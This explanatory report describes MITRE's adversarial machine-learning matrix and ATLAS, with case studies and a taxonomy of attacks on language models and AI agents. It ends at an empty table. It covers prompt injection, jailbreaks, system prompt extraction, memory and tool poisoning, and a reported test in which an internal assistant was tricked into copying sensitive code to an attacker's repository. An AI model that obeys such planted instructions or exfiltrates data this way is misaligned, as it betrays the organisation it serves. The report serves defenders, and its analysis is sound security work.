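*Exfiltration* includes membership inference and model inversion, as well as copying models or data from badly secured storage. Under *impact*, defacement means making a system misbehave for fun, as happened to Tay. Denial of service includes "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a language system waste energy. Ransomware is also in this column, since a company can't use its model while it can't open the model files.

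### Tactics for the subsystem, techniques in two colours

Unlike ATT&CK, whose tactics refer to a corporate network, the matrix applies every tactic to the machine learning subsystem. "Persistence", for example, means persistence in that subsystem. The subsystem is part of the network, but the matrix treats it separately to highlight what is unusual about attacks on it.

This changes the meaning of evasion more than that of the other tactics. An intruder in an office network evades its defences to stay hidden while he pursues another aim. Fooling a spam filter is much the same, because the filter is a defence. But if an attacker fools a face-recognition system into identifying him as someone else, the wrong answer may be all he wanted. The attack has then already succeeded at the evasion stage, and an analyst who expects the damage to appear in a later column may misjudge how far it has gone.

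The techniques taken from ATT&CK still refer to the wider network. Phishing, for instance, usually gives an attacker an employee's password or control of a computer, and the attacker then has to get from there to the model. Microsoft reported that attackers combined machine learning techniques with ordinary ones such as phishing and lateral movement (moving from one machine to another). The matrix includes phishing but has no column for lateral movement, so an analyst tracing the whole route also needs ATT&CK.

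The other departure is the colour coding, with orange for techniques specific to machine learning and white for those that come from ATT&CK and apply to any system. The matrix's creators introduced it because they had seen attackers use only ordinary techniques, only machine learning techniques, or both. The coding is useful because an analyst can see which attacks her existing tools may already cover and which will probably need help from a data scientist.

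The sorting is not always reliable. "Execution via API", "insecure storage" and "stolen intellectual property" are supposed to come from ATT&CK, but their descriptions mention only machine learning. For example, the attacks listed under "execution via API" are model stealing, replication, inversion, membership inference, online evasion and poisoning through feedback. An analyst who sees the technique in white and assumes that her ordinary monitoring covers it would miss most of these attacks.

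### Proofpoint's spam filter, column by column

Of the seven cases, the attack on Proofpoint's email security system best shows how the columns work. Security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers used a copy of the system's scoring model to write emails that the real system would score favourably. The conference talk that MITRE cites for the case was about how attackers could use machine learning for their own work, and InfoconDB's *42* (2019) has its abstract. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

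The table below places the steps in MITRE's summary under the seven tactics.

| Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The researchers collected the scores that Proofpoint's system wrote into email headers, and trained a copy of the model on them |
| Initial access | No break-in: anyone may send an email |
| Execution | No attacker's code ran on the victim's machines, though the emails served as queries to the model |
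| Persistence | None |
| Evasion | They searched for samples that worked against the copy, then used what they had learned to write emails that got favourable scores from the real system |
| Exfiltration | None, unless the copy was faithful enough to count as model stealing |
| Impact | Malicious emails could reach inboxes, which matches none of the listed techniques well |

A team that applied STRIDE to a mail filter's data-flow diagram might notice that the scores leave the company. That is information disclosure, but the score of a single message does not look very valuable. The team might also think of a reworded email, which fits none of the six categories well. The diagram would not show that the two problems are connected. If the team puts the steps of the attack in order, it can see that thousands of harmless-looking scores make it possible to copy the filter, and that the copy makes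 it much easier to find an email that gets through.

A defender can also see which parts of the attack she could not detect. The researchers searched for a successful email on their own computers, which do not appear in a diagram of the filter. She could notice them collecting scores at the start and sending the finished emails at the end, but nothing in between. Hiding the scores is therefore more useful than it seems. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, categorises the case only as an adversarial example at the deployment stage, which leaves out the step where the attack would have been easiest to stop.

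The diagram is better than the matrix for finding where the scores leaked. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) traces the leak to bounced mail. An outsider writes to an address that doesn't exist. The filter scores the message, adds the score to its header and passes it to the customer's own mail server. That server cannot deliver the message, so it sends a bounce back to the outsider with the score attached. A team that included bounces in its diagram would have found this data flow from the scoring service to an outsider. To close the route, Proofpoint suggests either rejecting mail to invalid addresses before it reaches the server or no longer adding the score header. The matrix covers the whole route under a general entry about exploiting an API.

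Proofpoint also disputed how much the attack achieved. It said the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of customers also had a newer engine that the method could not copy. Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the entry in the vulnerability catalogue is also cautiously worded, describing emails that receive better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". MITRE goes further and concludes that the researchers bypassed the system. The copying seems well established, but the public summaries leave some doubt about how often a malicious email would have got past a typical customer's full defences.

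### The other six cases

Three of the remaining cases are exercises by red teams, groups of security staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| Case | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Azure service | Microsoft red team | Used a valid account to find the model file and training data, searched for adversarial examples offline, then sent them to the live service |
| Edge AI product | Microsoft red team | Altered an image automatically against a public version of the model, then used it to fool the product |
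| Face identification | MITRE red team | Used a valid account to list the people the service could identify, trained a stand-in model and designed a physical patch that caused a chosen misidentification |
| Clearview AI | A security researcher | Registered an account through a configuration mistake |
| GPT-2 | Machine learning researchers | Trained their own version of the model from public information |
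| Tay | Ordinary Twitter users | Taught the chatbot to produce offensive tweets |

The Azure exercise is the best argument for putting ordinary and machine learning techniques in one table, because a specialist in either field alone would have seen only half of the attack. A security analyst might have noticed the suspicious use of an account and stopped investigating once the account was closed, while a data scientist might have noticed odd inputs at the live service without knowing that the attacker already had the model. The face identification exercise also combines both kinds of technique, but it ends with an object in front of a camera.

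The matrix can also classify attacks that use no machine learning technique, such as the one on Clearview AI, the face-recognition company. Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* explains that the server had a password, but anyone could register as a new user and reach the source code and the keys to cloud storage. The researcher, Mossab Hussein, used only "valid accounts", a white technique that is also in ATT&CK. MITRE reasonably concluded that companies need good ordinary security before they worry about more exotic attacks.

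MITRE also warned that an attacker with access to the training data could have poisoned it to make the deployed model misclassify whatever he chose, but it does not say that Hussein reached that data or that any poisoning happened. Clearview's founder, who was not a neutral source, said that no personally identifiable information or biometric identifiers were exposed, according to IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI’s internal data*. A training set for face recognition would normally contain both, so his account implies that the training data was not exposed.

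The GPT-2 case study fits less well because none of its steps involves breaking into OpenAI's systems or even querying them. OpenAI was releasing this language model in stages and had not yet published the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers read the public documentation, gathered similar data, adapted another public model called Grover and trained their own version. OpenAI's analysts could not have detected this work and had no intruder to remove.

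The case shows that keeping a model secret gives limited protection if its maker explains how to build it. But security analysts seldom decide what to publish. The case also fits poorly with MITRE's rules for new case studies, which ask for an attack that exploits a vulnerability in a production, commercial system. The descriptions also differ on what the researchers did. According to the description under replication, they started from Grover's pre-trained weights, but according to the case study, they used its initial hyperparameters, which are settings for the training process. If the case study is right, the researchers did not alter pre-trained weights, which is the technique the case is supposed to illustrate.

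Tay shows that an attacker needs neither skill nor special access. Data poisoning and defacement describe quite well what the chatbot's users did, but initial access does not, because they had ordinary Twitter accounts and Microsoft had invited them to chat. An analyst who waited for a sign of intrusion before checking the matrix's other columns would never have checked them.

Microsoft described the matrix as grounded in real attacks, and MITRE wrote that attackers were already at work outside the laboratory. Seven cases are weak evidence for this, especially since only the users who corrupted Tay set out to do harm. Researchers or red teams carried out the rest, and MITRE cites no published source for the three red team exercises. The cases show that attacks can work against commercial products, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals try.

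The seven cases also match the survey rather poorly. Four involve evasion, which only two organisations had named as their greatest concern, and only one involves poisoning, the most common choice. The selection may reflect what is convenient to test, since a red team can try evasion in a short exercise without damaging anything, whereas poisoning a live product would be slow and hard to undo. It is also possible that the organisations feared the wrong attack.

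### Model stealing twice, poisoning under evasion

Model stealing appears under both reconnaissance and exfiltration. ATT&CK also lists a technique under more than one heading when it serves several purposes. Stealing a model is exfiltration when a competitor wants a free copy of a product, and reconnaissance when a spammer wants a copy to practise on. Microsoft said that in its experience, stealing a model was a step towards evasion rather than the final goal.

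The descriptions do not make this distinction. The two entries are almost identical, and in both the attacker ends up with stolen intellectual property. They separate stealing from replication by how faithful the copy is, but set no threshold. The introduction released with the matrix defines extraction as recovering a "functionally equivalent" model, while the GPT-2 case study uses the same words for replication. An analyst who sees a customer send 50,000 queries cannot tell how faithful the resulting copy will be, so she cannot tell which technique the customer is using. It would be more useful to ask what the customer could do with the copy.

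Poisoning is more clearly in the wrong column. It was apparently put there because it can enable evasion, as when an attacker plants a backdoor in a spam filter. But Tay's users wanted to change what the chatbot said, not to get anything past it. Chaff data, which makes a model less accurate for everyone, is closer to denial of service.

The placement could also mislead someone who uses the matrix to plan monitoring. Evasion happens when the model receives a query, so she would monitor queries. To detect poisoning, which happens during training, perhaps months earlier, she would need to monitor who contributes data and how each new version of the model differs from the last. In the mail filter with user reports, the two kinds of monitoring use different records on different machines.

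A less noticeable problem is that the matrix lists "exploit the physical environment" under reconnaissance, although the technique's description is about fooling models with printed patterns. In MITRE's face identification exercise, reconnaissance meant finding out whom the service could identify, and the patch was used for evasion. ATLAS, the matrix's successor, has a different set of columns.

### No defences and no ranking

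The matrix's creators attached four warnings to it. They called it a first attempt that they would revise in response to feedback, and they planned a workshop for early 2021 with the AI Village, a group associated with the hacker conference DEF CON.

The makers also said that the matrix contained only known attacks, and asked readers to submit any that were missing. They used "known" broadly, however. None of the seven cases involves membership inference, model inversion or a sponge example, and for sponge examples the makers cite a research paper about what an attacker could do. MITRE's *ATLAS*, a later description of the project, makes this clearer by listing academic research on what is possible alongside real-world observations.

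The matrix also included no definitive defences, because researchers had not agreed on any. Its makers hoped to add some later, such as training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, and rounding confidence scores to make the model harder to copy. Microsoft had already recommended rounding in its 2019 guide, so the makers could have included at least some provisional advice. The organisations in the survey had asked for help with protecting their systems, detecting attacks and responding to them. The matrix named the attacks but lacked the detection ideas that Siva Kumar and colleagues had valued in ATT&CK.

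Finally, the matrix does not rank risks. It lists phishing and membership inference side by side without indicating which deserves more of an analyst's time. An analyst could borrow the severity ratings from Microsoft's 2019 guide, but the Proofpoint flaw suggests that the matrix's makers were right to be careful about ranking. The change log in *Proofpoint Email Protection Reverse Engineering Vulnerability* (2020) shows that NIST's analysts first rated the flaw's effect on both confidentiality and integrity as high. Less than five weeks later, they cut confidentiality to low and integrity to none. The final severity score of 3.7 out of 10 therefore reflects the leaked scores but gives no weight to getting a malicious email past the filter.

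## How MITRE ATLAS is built and maintained

The 2020 matrix was a set of documents in a public code repository. In June 2021 MITRE replaced it with ATLAS, which has its own website, numbered releases and a data file that programs can read. This made it practical to keep correcting and extending the matrix, as its makers had said they would.

MITRE (2021) numbered the first ATLAS data version 2.0.0, evidently counting the matrix as version 1. The release had 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, compared with seven tactics and seven case studies in 2020. MITRE took 14 of the tactics from version 9 of ATT&CK and added two for machine learning. The matrix was for security analysts, but Christina Liaghati of MITRE, quoted in *MITRE ATLAS* (Avendano, 2023), wanted ATLAS to help machine learning engineers as well.

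Judging by the creation dates in MITRE's data file for July 2026, MITRE cut the list of tactics to 12 in early 2022. It then added Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. The list now has 16 tactics again, 14 of which refer to an ATT&CK tactic.

### What became of the seven columns

The table compares the columns of 2020 with the tactics and techniques in ATLAS.

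| 2020 column | In ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Covers searches for information about the victim's AI. Collecting data and models is now Resource Development, identifying the model is Discovery, and building a copy is AI Attack Staging |
| Initial Access | Keeps its name. A ready-made model with a backdoor now falls under a technique called AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Execution | Means running malicious code. Querying a model through its interface is now AI Model Access |
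| Persistence | Now includes leaving poisoned training data or a manipulated model behind |
| Evasion | Renamed Defense Evasion and limited to avoiding detection. Fooling a model can also count as Initial Access or Impact |
| Exfiltration | Keeps its name and covers theft of models, data and other information about the AI system |
| Impact | Keeps its name and now includes eroding confidence in the AI system |

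These changes fix several faults of the matrix. The technique for fooling a model, now called Evade AI Model, is no longer confined to one column. HiddenLayer, which sells machine learning security, lists it under three tactics. Getting spam past a filter is a way in, getting malware past a detector is a way to avoid detection, and causing a false identification can be the final harm. The analyst has to work out which of these the attacker wanted, but it is useful to ask.

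Poisoning also has a more sensible place, under Persistence, because a backdoor in a spam filter keeps working after the company has closed the attacker's account.

### Access to the model and staging of the attack

The two tactics without an ATT&CK counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. MITRE defines AI Model Access broadly, from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where its data comes from, such as the street in front of a camera. An attacker may get into the machine that holds the model, use a public interface, or use a product that contains the model.

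In the mail filter example, an intruder on the scoring server, a customer who pays for the API, and an outsider who reads the scores in bounced mail (as in the attack on Proofpoint) all have model access, but only the intruder has broken in. ATT&CK has no stage for an attacker whose access is entirely legitimate, and the new tactic fills that gap. Attackers can use access through an interface to learn what kind of model they are dealing with, prepare an attack, or feed the model harmful input, according to a copy of the ATLAS entry held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A defender can use the column to ask who can get an answer from her own model and how much each answer reveals.

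AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model. One technique is to build a proxy model, which stands in for the victim's model. The ATLAS text in MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, counts copies made by querying that model as proxies. Another technique is to craft adversarial data, which MITRE defines in *Craft Adversarial Data* as inputs modified to have the effect the attacker wants, such as a wrong label, a missed detection or a higher energy bill.

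MITRE notes that some of these techniques are difficult to mitigate because the attacker can work offline, as the researchers who attacked Proofpoint did. A defender who finds such a step in the staging column knows to concentrate on the steps before and after it. MITRE also lists poisoning the target model under staging, but poisoning changes the victim's own data or model, so the victim has a chance to notice it.

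### Identifiers, case studies and mitigations

Every object in ATLAS has an identifier. Avendano explains that tactic identifiers begin with AML.TA, technique identifiers with AML.T and case study identifiers with AML.CS. A sub-technique's identifier adds three digits to that of its parent technique, so AML.T0043.003 is a way of carrying out AML.T0043.

In ATLAS, names change more often than identifiers. AML.TA0001 was called "ML Attack Staging" in 2023 and is now called "AI Attack Staging". This matters to companies that build ATLAS into their products. HiddenLayer, for example, tags alerts from its monitoring software with ATLAS identifiers, so a new name does not break the tags.

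A case study is a sequence of steps, each with a tactic and a technique. One of them, AML.CS0003, describes how researchers got past the malware detector of Cylance, a security company. They worked out which features the model relied on, then appended strings from clean files to known malware until the model accepted it. The final steps in HiddenLayer's version are:

1. Develop the means of attack (AML.T0017, under Resource Development).
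2. Modify the malware by hand (AML.T0043.003, under AI Attack Staging).
3. Evade the model (AML.T0015, under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact).

Because each step has an identifier, MITRE can reuse the step elsewhere. In October 2021, MITRE began showing case study steps on the pages of the techniques they illustrate (MITRE, 2021), so an analyst who looks up a technique can see who has used it and what they did before and after. MITRE also provides each case study as a layer for the ATLAS Navigator, a tool that highlights the study's techniques on the matrix.

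ATLAS also has mitigations, which the 2020 matrix lacked. MITRE links each one to the techniques it may help against. For example, PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry on crafting adversarial data lists Adversarial Input Detection (AML.M0015) as a mitigation, with the stages of a model's life at which to apply it, including data preparation and model engineering. A team can use these stages to decide who should do the work, but cannot learn from the link how well the defence works or how easily an attacker could get around it.

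All of this is available in YAML, a structured text format. Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* reproduces MITRE's instructions for developers, which include short programs for reading the file and schemas for checking that a new case study is structured correctly. MITRE also publishes the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information. MITRE's sample programs read a list of matrices at the top of the file, but the July 2026 file has a single matrix, with the tactics and techniques in separate sections. A company that wrote software for the old layout would have to adapt it to read the new one.

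### One technique, field by field

The table shows the entry for AML.T0000 in MITRE's July 2026 file, with the description shortened.

| Field | Content | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0000 | Label a report or a test so that others can find the same technique |
| Name | Search Open Technical Databases | Recognise the technique on the matrix |
| Description | Attackers search public research and technical documents to learn how and where an organisation uses AI | Check what her own company has published |
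| References | None | Normally, read the original research |
| Created and modified | May 13, 2021; May 27, 2026 | See whether the entry has changed since her last review |
| Platforms | Enterprise | Filter out techniques that do not apply to her kind of system |
| ATT&CK reference | T1596 | Find related material in ATT&CK |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | Judge how strong the evidence is |
| UUID and object type | A long code; "technique" | Nothing directly: these are for software |

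Three sub-techniques have entries of their own, for journals and conference proceedings, preprint repositories and technical blogs.

Suppose the company that runs the mail filter has a blog on which its engineers describe the open-source model they started from. According to MITRE's description, an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic proxy model. The description refers to the entry for that technique, AML.T0005. An analyst cannot stop people from reading the blog or identify a hostile reader, so the description is of little use for monitoring, but it is useful when the company decides what to publish.

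Other entries are more useful for detection. MITRE notes that when an attacker downloads public models or datasets from the victim's own servers, the victim gets some information about who took them. That entry's platform field is also more informative, listing predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), generative AI and agentic AI.

### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

The maturity field dates from version 5.0.0, which MITRE released in September 2025. It has three levels:

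- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- *Realized* means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident against such a system.

The 2020 matrix made no such distinction. Under the ATLAS definitions, a sponge example known only from a research paper would be classed as feasible, and the patch that MITRE's red team used to fool a face identification service would be classed as demonstrated. The poisoning of the chatbot Tay would be classed as realized, since its users set out to corrupt a public product.

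Analysts can now filter the matrix by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say this helps them prioritise, and it does help a team that has time for only a few techniques. But the maturity level describes the best evidence for a technique, not how often attackers use it, and a single incident is enough for a technique to be rated "realized". PromptRiskDB adds its own priority score to each technique, which suggests that some users want a ranking that ATLAS does not provide.

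A low level can also be misleading. MITRE rates reading a company's technical blog as only feasible, though anyone with a browser can do it, probably because victims rarely learn who read their blog and so nobody can document a case. A technique's level also may not apply to all its sub-techniques, so it helps to check each one. Searching technical databases counts as demonstrated overall, but of its three sub-techniques, only searching preprint repositories has reached that level.

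### Growth by release

MITRE's release notes give full counts for 2021 and September 2025. For later versions, some counts come from people who consulted MITRE's changelog or data. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* cites the changelog for version 5.1.0. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) used version 5.5.0, and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) indexed the data file for May 2026. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives an undated count that is probably the most recent.

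| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not listed | 13 |
| 2.2.0 | October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not listed | 15 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 5.5.0 | Early 2026 | 16 | 167, including sub-techniques | | Not given | Not given |
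| 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | 101 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| EC-Council's count | Undated | 16 | 170, apparently including sub-techniques | | 35 | 57 |

Some web pages, such as LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS*, give the figures for version 5.1.0 as those of version 5.4.0, from February 2026. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Vectra assigns the figures to 5.1.0 and notes that 5.4.0 added more.

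MITRE added 65 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS in the four years to September 2025 and another 55 in roughly the next half year. The pace increased because MITRE was extending the catalogue to AI agents and had more outside help, so it doesn't mean that attackers invented new methods at that speed.

Releases have also become more frequent. MITRE's list of updates has 18 entries from June 2021 to October 2025, or about one every three months, with a seven-month gap in 2024. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter announced a move to monthly releases, and version numbers now consist of a year and a month. A monthly release need not contain much new material; the July 2026 file still lists May 27 as the date MITRE last modified the collection.

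Frequent releases suit a field where new attacks appear quickly, but they make claims about coverage harder to compare. If a company claims to cover 90% of ATLAS, its customers need to know which version it means and whether it counted sub-techniques.

### Who decides what enters

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study, and MITRE maintains the files and publishes the result. Companies do much of the work. In 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group with corporate members, began a project called Secure AI to expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. They credit the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also set up new submission procedures and produced the first rapid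 response report, a quick analysis of a new incident.

MITRE developed the agent techniques in version 5.0.0 with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Such companies see attacks that MITRE would not see by itself, and their help is probably the main reason ATLAS has kept up with agents. They also benefit if the catalogue is full of threats their products detect. The maturity field is a partial safeguard, because contributors need an actual incident to have a technique marked as realized.

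In February 2026, MITRE created an independent advisory council to support the integrity and long-term future of ATT&CK (MITRE, 2026). A similar council could be at least as useful for ATLAS, which is smaller and changes faster, so a few contributors can have more influence on it.

### How ATLAS and ATT&CK divide the work

MITRE calls ATLAS and ATT&CK complementary. Broadly, ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and ATT&CK covers attacks on computer networks, including those in which the attacker uses AI. For example, ATT&CK covers the use of a language model to write phishing emails, while ATLAS covers copying a spam filter's model to get emails past the filter.

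ATT&CK has recently expanded its coverage of attackers' use of AI. According to the security site Hermes Codex, version 19, released in April 2026, added techniques and campaigns that document this use in live operations. Version 20 added more, including what MITRE describes as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

MITRE still organises ATT&CK by behaviour. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. Stealing passwords, for example, is the same action whether a person or an AI agent enters the commands. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* objects that ATT&CK does not yet cover the autonomous actions that make some attackers so dangerous, such as an agent running a whole attack and changing course along the way. It cites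 an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. Anthropic gave the attackers its maximum risk score of 100, although they used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers.

The score is Anthropic's own, so it is not independent proof. But the argument is good, because a list of techniques leaves out who or what chose them and how quickly. MITRE's approach works well for detecting a particular action, but the missing information matters a great deal to a defender who wants to know how long she has to respond.

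The division between the catalogues is not strict, either. ATLAS has a sub-technique for spearphishing with a language model (AML.T0052.000), in which the attacker uses AI and the victim may have no AI system. It also includes ordinary techniques, such as using valid accounts, because an intruder often needs them to reach a model.

Analysts who move between ATLAS and ATT&CK get limited help. Rahi and colleagues wanted to find out which methods of known attackers on hospitals could also threaten clinical AI systems. They counted only 33 explicit cross-references to ATT&CK in ATLAS version 5.5.0, which had 167 techniques. They relied on MITRE for those 33 and matched the rest themselves by tactic, labelling those matches as their own inferences. Their conclusion that the same attackers can reach clinical AI with unchanged methods therefore rests largely on their own judgement.

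Some gaps are unavoidable because techniques such as building a proxy model have no counterpart in ATT&CK. Others probably exist because nobody has done the work yet. Several ATLAS entries can also share one ATT&CK cross-reference. In the July 2026 file, AML.T0000 and two of its sub-techniques all point to T1596.

References to ATT&CK can also fall out of date. ATLAS still links its Defense Evasion tactic to the ATT&CK tactic TA0005. According to the security company SCYTHE, ATT&CK version 19 split its own Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which kept that identifier, and Defense Impairment, which became TA0112. Stealth is the better match, because ATLAS defines its tactic as avoiding detection. But switching off an AI-based malware detector, rather than evading it, now falls under Defense Impairment, to which ATLAS has no link.

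## ATLAS techniques against language models and AI agents

In early versions of ATLAS, MITRE assumed that the target was a trained model behind an interface. An attacker sent it inputs, studied the answers and tried to get a wrong one. In CIRCL's copy from November 2024, the entry on interface access lists only two final harms, evading the model and eroding its integrity. Those cover most of what can go wrong with a spam filter, but a language model may treat its input as an instruction, and an agent may act on that instruction by sending an email or deleting a file. MITRE kept the style of the matrix and added techniques for these systems.

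### Attacks through text

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. When someone asks a question, the assistant searches the company's documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant can also send email. The table shows five ways to attack it through text and the ATLAS tactics each one serves.

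| Attack | What happens to the assistant | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user types instructions that override the company's | Execution |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the assistant later reads | Execution, and Initial Access if the text is also his way in |
| Jailbreak | A user gets the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion |
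| System prompt extraction | A user gets the assistant to reveal the hidden instructions its operator gave it | Discovery or Exfiltration |
| Retrieval poisoning | Someone adds a false or hostile document to the collection the assistant searches | Persistence |

In a report on the agent OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) lists prompt injection under Execution. The placement makes sense because a sentence hidden in a document does to the assistant roughly what malicious code does to an ordinary program. It doesn't strictly fit, though, because the sentence is not code, and MITRE (2026) defines Execution in its July data file as running malicious code. MITRE last changed that definition in April 2025, five months before it released the first agent techniques.

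ATLAS lists jailbreaks under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. The first is defensible on the same grounds as elevation of privilege in STRIDE. The second is harder to justify because MITRE limits it to avoiding detection, and a user can talk a chatbot out of its safety rules without hiding anything from the company, which may log the whole conversation.

System prompt extraction can serve two tactics because attackers want the hidden instructions for different reasons. One attacker may want to learn which tools the assistant has, which falls under Discovery. A competitor may want to copy instructions that took months to refine, which falls under Exfiltration. Model stealing appeared in two columns of the 2020 matrix for a similar reason.

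The purpose of a prompt injection varies even more, since an attacker can use the hidden sentence to request anything the assistant is able to do. An analyst who records only "prompt injection" captures how the attacker got the assistant to act, but not what the attacker wanted. The analyst also needs to record what the assistant then did. Emailing a contract to an outsider belongs under Exfiltration, and deleting files belongs under Impact.

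Retrieval poisoning fits Persistence because the poisoned document stays in the collection after the company closes the attacker's account. It resembles training data poisoning, but the attacker does not have to wait for anyone to train a model. It is also easier to undo, because the company can delete the document once someone finds it.

### The agent techniques of September 2025

Most of ATLAS's first techniques for agents came from Zenity's open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE's release notes list a fifteenth, "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered", for hidden instructions that are set off by a user's action or some other event.

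Nearly all of them have a counterpart in ordinary intrusions. The table leaves out the sub-techniques.

| Technique | What the attacker does | Ordinary counterpart | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Gets instructions into the agent's memory or a running chat | Adding a program that starts with the computer | The addition is plain text, not a program |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Edits the agent's settings files | Changing a program's security settings | One edit affects every agent that shares the file |
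| RAG Credential Harvesting | Asks the assistant for passwords that staff left in documents | Searching shared drives for passwords | The assistant does the searching |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Reads the keys to other services in the agent's settings | Reading passwords in a configuration file | Very little, though one file may open many services |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Learns which data, tools and triggers the agent has | Listing a network's machines and administrators | The attacker is mapping what the agent can reach |
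| Data from AI Services | Has the service fetch documents or call tools | Collecting files from shared drives | One service may reach most internal documents |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Hides data in an email, document or customer record that the agent writes | Uploading files to a cloud storage site | The agent uses a tool that the company approved |

Context poisoning has two sub-techniques. Poisoning an agent's memory affects future chats, while poisoning a thread affects only the rest of that conversation. The conversation may still run for a long time and, according to MITRE's *Thread*, can involve several users if they share it. Malware scanners are of little use against either sub-technique, because a line in the agent's memory such as "send copies of invoices to this address" could be a genuine user preference.

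RAG credential harvesting can be harder to detect than a manual search for passwords. An intruder who searches shared drives opens many files, which monitoring software can flag. If the intruder asks an assistant instead, the logs may show only one employee asking one question. The best remedy is the long-standing practice of keeping passwords out of documents.

In a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, a company's internal AI assistant leaked sensitive code through an approved tool, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The assistant then copied the code there. Blocking unknown sites would not have helped, because the company had approved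 GitHub. By contrast, the ransomware gang of August 2021 sent its stolen files to MEGA, and an analyst might have questioned why anyone at the company was using that site.

Much of the danger comes from the agent's own permissions. In its definition of Lateral Movement, MITRE calls agents valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. An intruder who controls an agent may not need to break into anything else.

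### New techniques in 2026

Zenity describes five techniques from the first ATLAS update of 2026. Two carry out familiar attacks through whatever tools an agent has. In AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, the attacker uses the agent to look for passwords in connected services such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. In Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker gets the agent to delete files and so doesn't need a separate destructive program.

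AI Agent Clickbait means luring an agent that browses the web into clicking a link, copying code or visiting a page. Criminals have long built web pages that trick people into doing the same things, so Zenity exaggerates when it calls this a new class of attack that does not exist in traditional security models. But a page aimed at an agent can contain instructions in text that people never see, and nobody is there to become suspicious. Zenity illustrates the technique with an invented purchasing agent that reads instructions in a supplier's page and downloads a file.

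The AI Service API technique covers attackers who hide their communications in traffic to an AI provider. The case study behind it, SesameOp (AML.CS0042), describes a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. Intruders have hidden commands in other popular web services for years, also because the traffic looks normal. The victim does not need to be running an AI agent.

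The fifth technique, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, is easy to confuse with AI Agent Tool Poisoning and context poisoning. Suppose an attacker wants a company's agent to pay invoices to the wrong account. If he leaves a document with false bank details where the agent's search tool will fetch it, he is using AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If he changes the search tool itself, or the description of how to use it, he is using AI Agent Tool Poisoning. If he gets the agent to remember the false details, he is using context poisoning. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* also covers tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

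The agent pays the wrong account in each case, but the clean-up depends on the technique. A team may need to delete the document, reinstall an altered tool or erase the agent's memory. A single attack can use all three techniques, and undoing one leaves the others in place, so a team that finds one should check for the others.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own systems and direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Users extend it with *skills*, add-on packages that they share through an online registry. On February 9, 2026, MITRE published an investigation of four security incidents involving OpenClaw, the latest dated six days earlier. The investigation is apparently the first rapid response report that Cunningham and Dotter mention.

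MITRE matched the steps of incidents reported by the security community to ATLAS tactics and techniques, and combined the incidents into one graph of attack paths. It then looked for recurring techniques and listed possible mitigations. The table summarises the incidents. MITRE's summaries do not name a tactic for every step, so the table places some steps according to its definitions of the tactics.

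| Incident | What the researchers found | Path through the tactics |
|---|---|---|
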